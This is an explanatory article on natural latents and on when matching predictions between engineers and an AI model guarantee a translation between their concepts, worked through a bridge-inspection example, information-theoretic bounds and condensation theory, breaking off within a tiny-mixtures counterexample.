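# Trusting an AI's concepts where its predictions match ours

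## What it means for a model to share a human concept in one domain

An AI model makes its predictions using internal variables that no person chose. They are a by-product of training, which adjusts a neural network's many numerical settings until its outputs fit the data. Researchers can often find a pattern of activity in the network that behaves like a familiar concept. For example, they may label a pattern "toxic" if it is strong for insulting sentences and weak for polite ones. That pattern may be the concept people have, or it may only track the concept on the examples tried so far. The difference matters to the overseer, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on the pattern.

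Nobody has a general method for establishing that a model's concept matches a human one. One proposal would certify the match only within a domain where people and the model already make the same predictions. A domain here is a stated set of things to predict and situations to predict them in. The proposal draws on an old problem in the philosophy of science and on some recent mathematics. It is easy to overrate because "the same predictions" can mean several different things.

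### Observables, latents and a bridge

Suppose a highway agency maintains several hundred steel bridges. Gauges on the girders record strain, the tiny fraction by which steel stretches under load. Some years later, inspectors log the cracks in each bridge. A panel of engineers and an AI model both receive the drawings and maintenance records, and both give probabilities for the future strain readings and the later crack survey. Researchers have found a pattern of activity inside the model that they call "structurally sound". The agency's safety director, the overseer in this example, wants to use it to decide which bridges stay open.

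The strain readings and crack counts are observables, available directly to both the engineers and the model. Soundness is a latent, a variable that no instrument measures but that the engineers use to explain why a bridge with unremarkable strain today also tends to have few cracks later. The model's latents are whatever internal variables it uses to get from the records to its probabilities.

Predictive agreement means that the two parties assign the same, or nearly the same, probabilities to the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state the exact version for two idealized reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of one environment. Write X for the observables, and M_A and M_B for the two models. Agreement then requires, for every possible outcome x,

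P[X = x | M_A] = P[X = x | M_B].

The latents do not appear in this equation. Each party has already averaged over its own, and only the resulting forecasts have to coincide.

Concept match holds when the values of the model's latents determine the value of the human one, meaning there is a function f such that, within the domain, human latent = f(model latents). The human latent doesn't have to determine the model's latents in return. For example, the model might have separate variables for metal fatigue, corrosion and worn bearings but no single variable for soundness. The match would still hold if those three together determined what the engineers call sound.

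The director needs to know what the latent represents because closing a bridge depends on whether it will carry its loads with a margin to spare, and much of that never shows up in a reading. If she needed only strain readings and crack counts, she could just check the model's forecasts against the record. Suppose the latent labeled "structurally sound" really corresponds to "maintenance crews visit often". On most of the agency's bridges, frequent visits go along with normal strain and few cracks, so the forecasts are good. But if crews visit a bridge every week because it is falling apart, the latent would wrongly mark it as sound.

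### Same predictions, different insides

Inferring the latent from the forecasts is difficult because, as Wentworth and Lorell write, different models can make exactly the same testable predictions and yet have radically different internal structures. The problem is associated with the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote about theories with the same observable consequences in a 1975 paper.

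An example with two strain gauges is enough to show this. In the engineers' model, a passing truck is equally likely to be heavy or light. Each gauge reads high 90% of the time when the truck is heavy and 10% of the time when it is light, and the two readings are independent given the truck's weight. The chance that both read high is then ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01, or 41%. The chance that both read low is also 41%, and each of the two mixed results has a chance of 9%.

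A second model has no trucks in it. The first gauge reads high or low with equal probability, and the second gauge copies the first with probability 0.82. Both read high with probability ½ × 0.82, again 41%, and the other three results match too, so no number of readings from these two gauges could tell the models apart. But the second model's variables don't determine whether the truck was heavy. When both gauges read high, the engineers put the chance of a heavy truck at about 99%; when the gauges disagree, they put it at 50%. Someone who knew the value of every variable in the second model would know both readings, but would still guess wrong about the truck half the time when the gauges disagree. The second model therefore lacks the concept of a heavy truck, even though its predictions about the gauges match the first model's exactly.

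The forum essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a more practical version. Alice models a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large, messy neural network. They arrive at about the same odds whenever they try to set up a bet, so neither can win money from the other, but only Alice's model has a variable called the die's bias. A more extreme case is an AI that forecasts what people will do with strawberries by simulating every particle involved. Its forecasts could be excellent even if the concept "strawberry" played no part in the computation. A person could write a rule that picks strawberries out of the particle data, but most of the information would come from that person. This is a weakness in defining a match by whether the human latent can be computed from the AI's model. With a complicated enough f, a great deal can be computed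 from a sufficiently detailed model, and the overseer would learn little about how that model works.

Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach tied a statement's meaning to what could verify it, so they saw theories with identical observable consequences as one theory in different words, not as rivals. They were plainly right about some cases, such as a theory in meters and the same theory in feet, or a map in Cartesian coordinates and one that gives distance and bearing from the center. The internals differ in each pair, but a fixed formula converts one into the other, which is what concept match requires. The copying model has no such formula, so the verificationist argument does not apply to it. An overseer has to find out whether such a formula exists for the model she is overseeing.

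In real cases, human and AI concepts usually seem to converge, at least to a large extent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down what a word might refer to. Neural networks also seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and engineers have had success grafting parts of one network onto another. But Wentworth and Lorell are clear that convergence is not guaranteed, and a director deciding whether to close a bridge would presumably want stronger assurance.

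### The case of mass

Newton's and Einstein's mechanics are a well-studied pair of models that agree in one domain and disagree outside it. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, mv. In Einstein's, it is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Many textbooks have included the extra factor in the mass. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* gives the result as M = m/√(1 − v²/c²), where M is the relativistic mass, which grows with speed, and m is the proper mass or rest mass, which does not.

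At low speed the factor is close to 1 + v²/2c². The Earth goes around the Sun at about 30 km/s, a ten-thousandth of light speed, so the two theories' predictions for the momentum of a body moving that fast differ by about 5 parts in a billion. The difference is about 0.5% at a tenth of light speed and 15% at half of light speed.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, argued that Newton and Einstein did not share the concept of mass, even for slow bodies. Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. In a passage that Norton (2010) quotes at length in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, Kuhn grants that one can measure the two masses in the same way at low speeds, but insists that "even then they must not be conceived to be the same". Norton offers a mathematical parallel in the functions y = x and y = sin x. They almost coincide near zero, differing by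 less than 0.2% at x = 0.1, but they are still different functions, and at x = π the first equals about 3.14 and the second equals zero.

Hartry Field gave a different answer in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, and also that a body's mass does not change with its speed. In relativity, relativistic mass times velocity gives the momentum, but relativistic mass changes with speed. Proper mass does not change with speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Whichever quantity we take Newton to have meant, one of his central statements is true and the other is false. According to the summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that "mass" as Newtonians used it does not determinately refer to either quantity but partially refers to both.

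No low-speed measurement would have helped, which is uncomfortable for an overseer. At 30 km/s the two candidates differ by those same 5 parts in a billion, and for a body at rest they are equal. A Newtonian and a relativist could have agreed about every cannonball and planet for a century without settling which of the two quantities the word stood for.

Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* considers people who say "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight. A 30-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 10-kilogram rock on Earth but presses on the ground with only about half the force, so there is no fact about which is heavier in these people's sense. But if one rock has both more mass and more weight, it is determinately heavier. "More massive than" has the same flaw. A 1.1-kilogram body at rest has more rest mass than a 1-kilogram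 body moving at half the speed of light, but the moving body has more relativistic mass, about 1.15 kilograms. The two orderings practically never conflict for slow bodies.

This is fairly good news for a claim limited to a domain. Where the candidate meanings give the same verdict, nobody needs to choose between them, so the director can rely on "sound" for ordinary bridges even if the engineers use the word a little loosely. But its record with ordinary bridges doesn't justify relying on it for unusual ones. Kuhn's standard for sharing a concept is also stricter than concept match requires. Being able to compute one quantity from another to within a few parts in a billion is a much weaker relation than having the same concept, and an overseer can hope to test only the weaker relation.

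Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this does not normally leave it indeterminate what a term refers to. For Norton, whether imprecision causes trouble depends on how close together the possible referents are. Suppose each coin in a bag weighs about 5 grams and the coins together weigh 51. Dividing gives 10.2, but the bag must hold 10 coins because the count has to be a whole number. With functions, there is always another candidate arbitrarily close by, so any error leads to a different one. Rough agreement may be enough to identify concepts if they are like coin counts, in which case Kuhn's example fails, but it is not enough if they are like functions. A network's internal activity is a list of continuously varying numbers, so it does have close neighbors, but researchers have to find out for each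 concept whether those neighbors would support the same predictions.

### Three ways to agree in part

A capable model's predictions will rarely match people's completely. They may match only for some things, only in some domains, or only approximately.

The engineers and the model may agree on only some observables, such as strain and cracks, and disagree about how fast the paint will fail. Similarly, a Newtonian and a relativist who agree about collisions between slow bodies will disagree about uranium nuclei, which lose roughly a thousandth of their mass when they split. Such disagreement need not rule out a shared concept. Wentworth and Lorell say that the observables their equation covers can be a subset of what the two parties make predictions about. In a comment on *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a reader worried that an AI can learn from variables that people can't learn much from.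 The reply was that the framework applies wherever the two agree about some parts of the world, even if they learned from different sources and predict differently elsewhere. The overseer still has to ask whether the disputed observable bears on her concept. Paint probably doesn't bear much on soundness, but the load at which a girder buckles certainly does.

They may also agree on an observable only under some conditions. The two theories give nearly the same momentum for planets but very different values for particles in an accelerator. Similarly, the model and the panel might agree about ordinary highway spans in mild climates but disagree about a bridge at forty below, or one that a barge has struck. The danger is that the forecast itself may not show when conditions are outside the domain where the two agree.

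They may also agree only to a degree, such as to within five parts in a billion or half a percent. When the predictions are probabilities, the size of a gap can be hard to judge by eye. Paul Feyerabend, who independently made an argument like Kuhn's, used heat as an example. In classical thermodynamics, heat cannot flow by itself from cold to hot, whereas in molecular theory such a flow is possible but extremely improbable for anything the size of a kettle. In practice nobody will ever see the difference in a kettle, but the jiggling of a tiny particle in water, visible under a microscope, violates the classical law.

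For mass, a formula links the limit on situations to the limit on degree. An overseer who can tolerate a fractional error ε in momentum can use Newtonian mechanics up to a speed of about c√(2ε). A tolerance of one percent allows speeds up to 14% of light speed, and one part in a million allows a little over 400 km/s. Nobody has a formula like that for bridges, so she would have to measure the error inside the domain and the position of its edge separately.

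The distinction matters most when someone reports a single figure. Suppose the agency hears that the model and the panel "agree 98%". That average could mean that their forecasts are identical on 98 bridges out of 100 and very different on the other two, that they differ slightly on every bridge, or that they match exactly on 49 of the 50 quantities that both forecast. In the first case, the director needs a way to recognize in advance the bridges where the forecasts will differ. In the second, she needs to know how much a small forecast error can affect the latent. In the third, she needs an engineer to tell her whether soundness depends on the remaining quantity.

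### The proposal

In an online discussion of the natural latents paper, one commenter suggested that partial agreement in predictions might be enough for a partial match in concepts. The commenter had noticed that the mathematics requires little of the two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice may be much smarter than Bob and have far more computing power to extract information from the data, but there should still be a mapping between the concepts they use internally in domains where Bob's predictions are not much worse than Alice's. So if a superintelligence is not much better than humanity at modeling some specific part of reality, an approximate mapping should exist between humanity's latents for that part and some of the superintelligence's.

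The commenter's reading depended on the theorems still holding when agreement is only approximate. Wentworth confirmed the reading but added that they do not always hold in that case. The latents must also meet the paper's requirements for being "natural", since the copying model shows that predictive agreement alone is not enough.

The proposal is attractive because it requires people to keep up with the AI in only one domain. A model might be far better than the panel at metallurgy and weather forecasting, but the engineers could still understand its concept of a sound bridge, provided they forecast strain and cracks nearly as well as it does. Another participant in the discussion added that once the match is in place, the AI can take in observations that people have not seen, and people can in principle read the variable they care about from the AI's latent without looking at those observations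 themselves. For the agency, the model would go through every gauge on every bridge, and the director would read each bridge's soundness from the latent.

The same participant saw a difficulty, because people often care about things that typical sensor readings fall far short of determining. A bridge's soundness may well be one of them, if a flaw deep in a weld can leave the strain readings normal and be missed by the crack survey until the weld fails.

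## When shared predictions guarantee a translation between concepts

The copying model predicted the two strain gauges exactly as the engineers did, but nobody could have read a truck's weight from its variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this failure cannot happen if the engineers' latent satisfies a condition called redundancy and the other model's latent satisfies one called mediation. They also prove that when the engineers' latent itself mediates, no condition weaker than redundancy rules out the failure for every mediating latent the other model might use.

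### Mediation and redundancy

Alice stands for the engineers, with latent Λ_A, and Bob stands for the AI model, with latent Λ_B. They assign the same probabilities to the observables X. They must also agree on a way to split X into two parts, X₁ and X₂. For the bridges, X₁ could be the strain readings and X₂ the later crack survey.

A latent mediates between the two observables if they are independent given its value:

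P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

Rolls of a biased die are the standard example. Early rolls help to predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from early ones. The independence only has to hold within the party's own model. Strain and cracks could be related in some way that Bob's model leaves out, and his latent would still count as a mediator.

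A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) and Λ = f₂(X₂). Wentworth and Lorell's example is the color of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close, since any sizable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and the molecules in distant chunks are otherwise practically unrelated.

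In the two-gauge example, the truck's weight mediates perfectly, because the gauges are independent given the weight in the engineers' model. But the weight is not redundant, because a single gauge identifies a heavy truck only 90% of the time.

### Why the translation has to exist

Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once we fix a value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so it is independent of itself, which is only possible if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines a single value of Alice's, and this mapping is the function f that concept match requires.

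Alice and Bob must agree on the observables because the argument combines a fact about Alice's distribution, that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), with the independence, which is a fact about Bob's. If Bob thought it fairly likely that strain and cracks would indicate different values of soundness, the two facts could not be combined this way. Even small disagreements can sometimes seriously weaken the argument (the "tiny mixtures" problem), but a version of the theorem based on Solomonoff's universal prior avoids this.

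To read a human concept from an AI, then, the human latent must be redundant and the AI's latent must mediate. Neither latent has to meet the other's condition. The engineers can check their concept for redundancy by asking whether they could judge soundness from the strain readings alone, and also from the crack survey alone. For the model, someone has to find a set of internal variables that leaves strain and cracks independent in the model's forecasts. If instead the AI's latent were redundant and the engineers' latent mediated, the engineers could understand the AI's variable but might not find their own concept in the AI. When both latents are natural, each determines the other.

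### Why nothing weaker will do

Alice knows only that Bob's latent mediates. Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates because, once X₁ is known, it has no variation left to correlate with X₂. He could equally use X₂. So if Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The copying model used X₁ in this way, with the first gauge's reading as its latent.

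*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) gives an earlier version of the argument, in which Alice and Bob have a spreadsheet with many columns. Bob may take all the columns but one as his latent, so Alice must be able to recover her latent from the spreadsheet after any one column is deleted. This is a weaker requirement than being able to recover it from any single column.

The argument only singles out natural latents if Alice's latent is also a mediator. Without that assumption, she could choose a constant, which translates into any model but carries no information. The redundancy requirement comes from asking for a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob. A particular AI might well contain a variable for truck weight even though two gauges could never guarantee it. If redundancy fails, the overseer loses the guarantee and has to look inside the model.

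The Bob who uses X₁ also shows that the guarantee can hold even when people supply all the understanding, as in the strawberry problem. His latent determines a redundant human latent, but the translation is just f₁, the engineers' own rule for judging soundness from strain. The guarantee would also cover an AI that merely stored the strain readings. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, for expecting better in practice. Every mediator must determine a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, and a system that can keep only limited information between taking in X₁ and predicting X₂ should tend to represent it.

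### Two batches of coin flips

Real concepts will satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem needs error terms. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certainty. The redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ are the entropy left in Alice's latent after someone sees X₁ or X₂. The mediation error ε_med is the KL divergence between Bob's actual distribution and one in which his latent mediates perfectly. The bound is

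H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂,

where the left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once we know Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The human latent is the median of the first batch, and the AI's is the coin's bias. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so ε₁ is also zero. The second batch almost determines the first batch's median, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining by a short computation.

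Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips let us estimate a coin's bias to within about three percentage points either way, and about 6% of coins are that close to even. The second batch is little help in telling which side of those coins came up more often in the first, but for any other coin we can almost certainly tell.

Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate, which they leave as an exercise, lowers this to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bounds are only somewhat loose here.

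An overseer would probably prefer an error rate to a number of bits. By a standard inequality, always guessing the likeliest value gives an error rate of at most half the uncertainty in bits, so 0.12 bits means being wrong at most 6% of the time. In the coin example, the guess "heads, if the bias favors heads" is actually wrong a little over 1% of the time.

Grouping gauges makes the bound useful for the truck. One gauge leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the truck's weight, so the bound with two gauges is 0.94 bits, barely below the initial uncertainty of one bit. Suppose the agency instead mounts ten such gauges on the left girder and ten on the right, and treats each girder's readings as one observable. Each set of ten leaves less than 0.003 bits, so any model whose latent mediates between the girders must determine the truck's weight to within 0.006 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend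 this kind of grouping in general. For 1,000 rolls of a die, they suggest treating the first 500 as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

### What noise costs

Exact natural latents almost never exist in noisy data. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why using two quantities from the 1970s. One comes from Gács and Körner, who asked how much information two people can each extract from their own observation and be certain of agreeing on. If both see the same fair bit, the answer is one bit. If there is a 1% chance that the second person sees a random bit instead, the answer drops to zero, although the two observations still have 0.955 bits of mutual information. Every combination of the two bits is then possible, so no informative function of one observation always equals a function of the other.

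Wyner asked how much information a latent must carry to explain a correlation completely. An exact natural latent exists only when his answer equals Gács and Körner's, which is the amount that can be extracted with certainty. For the two strain gauges, Wyner's answer is 0.74 bits and Gács and Körner's is zero, while the gauges share 0.32 bits. The engineers' concept of a truck is exactly the explanation that Wyner's construction gives, so the trouble with it doesn't come from a clumsy choice of concept.

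A companion post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), asks how small the two kinds of error can be together. It measures failures of redundancy by a "remainder", the information that one observable still adds about the latent after someone has seen the other. For any latent and any pair of observables,

sum of the two remainders = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + mediation error.

Here I(Λ; X₁, X₂) is the information the latent carries about the observables, and I(X₁; X₂) is the information the two observables share. For the truck, the sum is 0.74 − 0.32 + 0 = 0.42 bits, or 0.21 bits per gauge.

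The post then works out the best possible trade-off for two measurements that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. A latent that explains the whole correlation must leave a remainder of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for one of them, which is 0.42 bits at a correlation of 0.8. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, but drops to zero when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving 0.05 bits of the correlation unexplained cuts the remainder from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. But no latent can get both the unexplained correlation and the remainder below 0.16 bits at that correlation, or below about 0.21 bits when the correlation is close to 1.

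The post concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept always holds a remainder relative to ours. A useful match is still possible, because this limit applies to a single latent that has to satisfy both redundancy and mediation, and the overseer needs redundancy from one latent and mediation from another. In the coin example, the exact bias mediates perfectly, but the second batch always adds about half a bit about it, however long the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. Either batch nearly determines the median, but the median accounts for little of what the batches share, since they share almost four bits of information and it carries at most one. Neither is a good natural latent, yet the median can still be read from the bias very reliably.

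So the engineers would do better to certify a coarse concept, such as whether a bridge can carry its legal load, than a soundness score with three decimal places. Even the coarse concept will be unreliable for bridges whose capacity is close to the legal load.

The remainder belongs to a softer form of redundancy, which lets a latent contain some noise of its own. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a softer natural latent exists, a strict one exists with comparable error. They published a proof in 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. *Redux* gave a new proof in August 2026. The result is useful in practice because the softer kind is relatively easy to look for in data. Researchers can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then compute the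 strict latent from them.

### Applying the theorem inside a domain

The theorem covers predictions that agree on only some observables, but Wentworth and Lorell do not work out the case where predictions agree only in some situations, such as ordinary loads in mild weather. The bound below is this reference's own calculation, using their definitions and one of their lemmas.

Let D be the event that a situation falls inside the domain, and suppose D limits each observable separately. For example, the domain might require the strain reading to be within one range and the crack count within another.

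Redundancy is the easier half. The uncertainty that X₁ leaves about Alice's latent is an average over situations inside and outside the domain, and the outside part can't be negative. Telling someone whether the situation is inside can't increase the average either. Therefore

H(Λ_A | X₁) ≥ P(D) × H(Λ_A | X₁, D),

and the redundancy error inside the domain is at most ε₁/P(D). The same holds for X₂.

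For mediation, let P be Bob's distribution, and let Q be the distribution that keeps his latent and its relation to each observable but makes the observables exactly independent given the latent. The KL divergence from P to Q is ε_med. This is at least P(D) times the divergence from P to Q after we restrict both to the domain D. Q still mediates exactly after the restriction, because restricting X₁ and X₂ separately cannot make them depend on each other given the latent. By Wentworth and Lorell's "factorization transfer" lemma, a distribution's mediation error is at most its KL divergence from a distribution that mediates exactly. So Bob's mediation error inside the domain is at most ε_med/P(D).

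Together these give

H(Λ_A | Λ_B, D) ≤ (ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂) / P(D).

Alice and Bob only have to agree on the probabilities within the domain. If they disagree about how likely the domain is, the mediation error is divided by Bob's P(D) and the redundancy errors are divided by Alice's.

A domain that covers half of all situations at most doubles the error. One that covers 5% can multiply it by twenty. In the coin example, that would raise the bound from 0.12 bits to 2.4, which is useless because a median has only one bit of entropy. The actual error depends on which cases the domain includes. Suppose it includes only coins that give between 450 and 550 heads in both batches, which happens about 8% of the time. The uncertainty that the second batch leaves about the first one's median then rises from 0.058 bits to about 0.65, close to the limit of 0.70, because the domain includes nearly all the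 difficult coins. A domain of clearly lopsided coins would have almost no error.

The mediation half of the calculation fails if membership in the domain depends on the two observables jointly. Suppose that, among equally sound bridges, a high strain reading and a bad crack count are independent and each has a 50% chance. If the domain includes only bridges with at least one of these warning signs, then a normal strain reading inside it guarantees a bad crack count. The two observables now share 0.25 bits of information that soundness does not explain. The mediation error was zero before the restriction, so no multiple of it can bound the error inside the domain, even though the domain covers 75% of the bridges.

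An agency could easily do this by accident. If it keeps only the bridges where the panel's and the model's forecasts for strain and cracks both turned out well, it is selecting on the two outcomes together. It is safer to define the domain by things that everyone knows beforehand, such as span type and climate, and then check that the latent still mediates among those bridges. (If the parties agreed everywhere, this wouldn't matter so much, because the error in the translation is itself an average and can grow by at most 1/P(D) in any domain. The problem arises when they agree only inside the domain and the overseer has to apply the theorem there.)

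### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation gives a second way to guarantee a translation between concepts. It handles many observables and many latents at once, with each latent relevant to a different group of observables.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor arrives with several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, the clerks do best to put differential equations in a separate notebook with both tags. If they copied the material into both the fluid mechanics and population dynamics notebooks, a clerk would have to fetch it twice for a visitor who asks about both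 subjects.

In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents, the questions are observables and the amount of text is entropy. To answer any group of questions, the clerk must fetch at least as much text as the joint entropy of the answers. A perfect condensation achieves that minimum for every group.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example with three words. A coin flip selects animals or tools as the topic, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The best arrangement has one latent for the topic, tagged with all three words, and one for each word's remaining bit. Answering a question about the first two words then takes three bits, the minimum. The same question takes four bits if each word is stored whole, because the topic is counted twice. It also takes four if the topic is tagged with only the last two words, even though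 the latents carry the right information.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observables must match. For any group of observables, all the latents in one model that bear on the whole group together determine the corresponding latents in the other model, and vice versa. An approximate version covers models that score nearly as well as possible.

According to *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026), a condensation is perfect when each latent can be recovered from any one of its observables and the broader latents account for all the dependence among the narrower ones. These are the redundancy and mediation conditions for natural latents, applied at every level. The post also proves that a nearly perfect score implies approximate forms of both, and that the converse holds under somewhat stronger conditions. A natural latent over some observables,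 together with whatever is left over in each, forms a two-level condensation. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

For an overseer, the main difference is that Wentworth and Lorell only require the AI to have a mediator, and a stored copy of X₁ is enough. Condensation penalizes such a copy because it fills a shared latent with details that matter to only one observable. An overseer would therefore learn more about how the model organizes its knowledge from a match between two good condensations, but somebody would have to show that the model's latents score well.

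That requirement may be hard to meet. Demski notes that some data have no perfect or even approximate condensation, and that the theory does not account for the amount of computation required. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, relaxes the conditions so that a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough set of its observables. In one example, a bag holds biased dice and each observation is the sum of two rolls, so no single observation reveals a die's bias but many together do. If the latents within each model also concern clearly different sets of observations, the two models' latents should match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of latents in one model determines each latent in the other.

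Ordinary scenes may lack the separation. For example, the shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches are different concepts, but someone who hasn't seen the branch doesn't quite know the shape of the tree. Eisenstat calls the dice example a bit artificial and would like better ones.

Kirchner tried the score on small language models, extracting features from a model's internal activity in several ways and measuring how efficiently each set described the text. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, got 86% of the way to the ideal score. It also did better than a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, on the openings of children's stories. But principal components did clearly better on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, since a few broad yes-or-no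 features narrow down 50 options better than a few that each recognize a single word. Kirchner stresses that none of this tests Eisenstat's theorem, which would require training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they found the same concepts for the same groups of words.

### Concepts that no observable settles

If neither the gauges nor the crack survey can reveal a flawed weld, they leave a lot of entropy in soundness, so ε₁ and ε₂ are large and the bound is useless. Many of the concepts people most want to find in an AI are probably like this.

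Grouping observations helps when a concept describes a kind of thing. In an earlier essay, Wentworth and Lorell consider the general properties of dogs, which nobody could infer from one dog. Two random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs would each give a decent estimate of those properties, and the sets would be roughly independent given the properties, so the properties are a natural latent over the two sets. The soundness of one particular bridge is harder, because readings from a thousand other bridges won't reveal the condition of its weld.

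The engineers could also choose more informative observables. The theorem applies even if neither party has seen an observable, as long as both give it the same probabilities. X₁ might be the result of loading the bridge until it bends, and X₂ what a metallurgist would find on cutting the welds open. Those two would come much closer to settling whether the bridge was sound. But an agency will hardly ever carry out such tests, so it will have few chances to check whether the model's forecasts agree with the engineers'.

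Other concepts depend on how observations combine. A commenter on the same essay by Wentworth and Lorell asked how the theory would deal with "synergistic" information, which no part of a system carries alone. For example, the heights of two bearings together determine whether they match, but the height of one gives no information about this. If each bearing is an observable, redundancy fails completely. The agency could measure both bearings on two occasions and treat each occasion as an observable, but it would have to know in advance to combine the heights.

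For a concept such as "toxic", the choice of observables can change which concept the guarantee covers. If two large panels of readers rated the same sentences, their average ratings might well be nearly redundant. The theorem's guarantee would then apply to the latent for what such panels rate as toxic. An overseer who means something else by the word, such as what actually harms the reader, would have a guarantee about the wrong concept. This is probably the most serious limit on the theorem's use, because no improvement in the AI or the mathematics would remove it.

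### Wentworth's warning about language models

In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, a reader asked Wentworth how the results might lead to applications in AI safety. He answered that anyone trying to apply them directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused about natural abstractions", and about language and agency too. In *The Plan*, he describes his own program of working out the basic theory of agency and abstraction before doing interpretability work that can be expected to generalize.

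He didn't explain the reasons there, but some of the difficulties are easy to see. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while the engineers assign them to strain readings. Someone can ask the model for the probability of a high reading, but it would take further work to show that its answer comes from the internal variables that researchers have labeled "structurally sound", or that the model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. The theorem assumes that Bob has one consistent set of probabilities.

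Mediation is also too easy to satisfy in these models. As a language model processes text, its internal activity retains much of what came earlier to predict what comes next. All of that activity together may mediate between the first half of a report and the second because it contains the first half. The theorem would then hold, but the translation would amount to reading the report. A narrower pattern of activity would be more informative, but researchers would have to show that it mediates between the two halves.

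The warning is an opinion about how ready the theory is. The proof covers any system with definite probabilities and a latent that mediates between the observables, which could include a neural network. But an overseer can't assume that a language model meets these conditions just because its forecasts look right. She would have to pick the internal variables, measure how much dependence between the observables they leave unexplained, and put that number into the bound.

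## How close the predictions must be

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give every outcome exactly the same probability. No panel of engineers will agree with an AI model that precisely, so an overseer needs to know what she can still conclude when the two sets of forecasts are only close. That depends heavily on how she measures closeness. She might count how often the two sides give the same top answer, or take the average KL divergence between their forecasts. The forecasts can score very well on both measures even when the concepts behind them have almost nothing in common.

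### A million-bit cable

The post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample about a communication channel. Suppose a gauge on a bridge sends a million bits of strain data down a cable to the agency's office. X₁ is the string the gauge sends and X₂ is the string that arrives. Alice and Bob both consider all possible values of X₁ equally likely. Alice believes the cable works, so X₂ = X₁. Bob believes it is broken and the office receives a million random bits unrelated to X₁. Each still gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion.

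The KL divergence from Alice to Bob depends on the outcomes Alice expects, which are pairs of identical strings. She gives any particular matching pair a probability of about 2⁻ᴺ, where N is one million, the number of bits in each string. Bob can account for a match only by supposing that the cable works, so he gives the same pair 2⁻⁵⁰ × 2⁻ᴺ. The ratio is 2⁵⁰, so the divergence is 50 bits. In the other direction, Bob expects two unrelated strings and gives any particular pair a probability of about 2⁻²ᴺ. Alice has to suppose that the cable is broken, so she gives that pair 2⁻⁵⁰ × 2⁻²ᴺ, and the divergence is again 50 bits.

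Bob's natural latent is empty, because in his view nothing connects the two ends. An empty latent is perfectly redundant, and it fails to mediate only if the cable works, in which case the strings share a million bits. Its mediation error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent is the message, X₁. It mediates perfectly, and X₂ determines it unless the cable is broken, so its redundancy error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are very nearly natural, yet Alice's contains a million more bits of information about the strings than Bob's.

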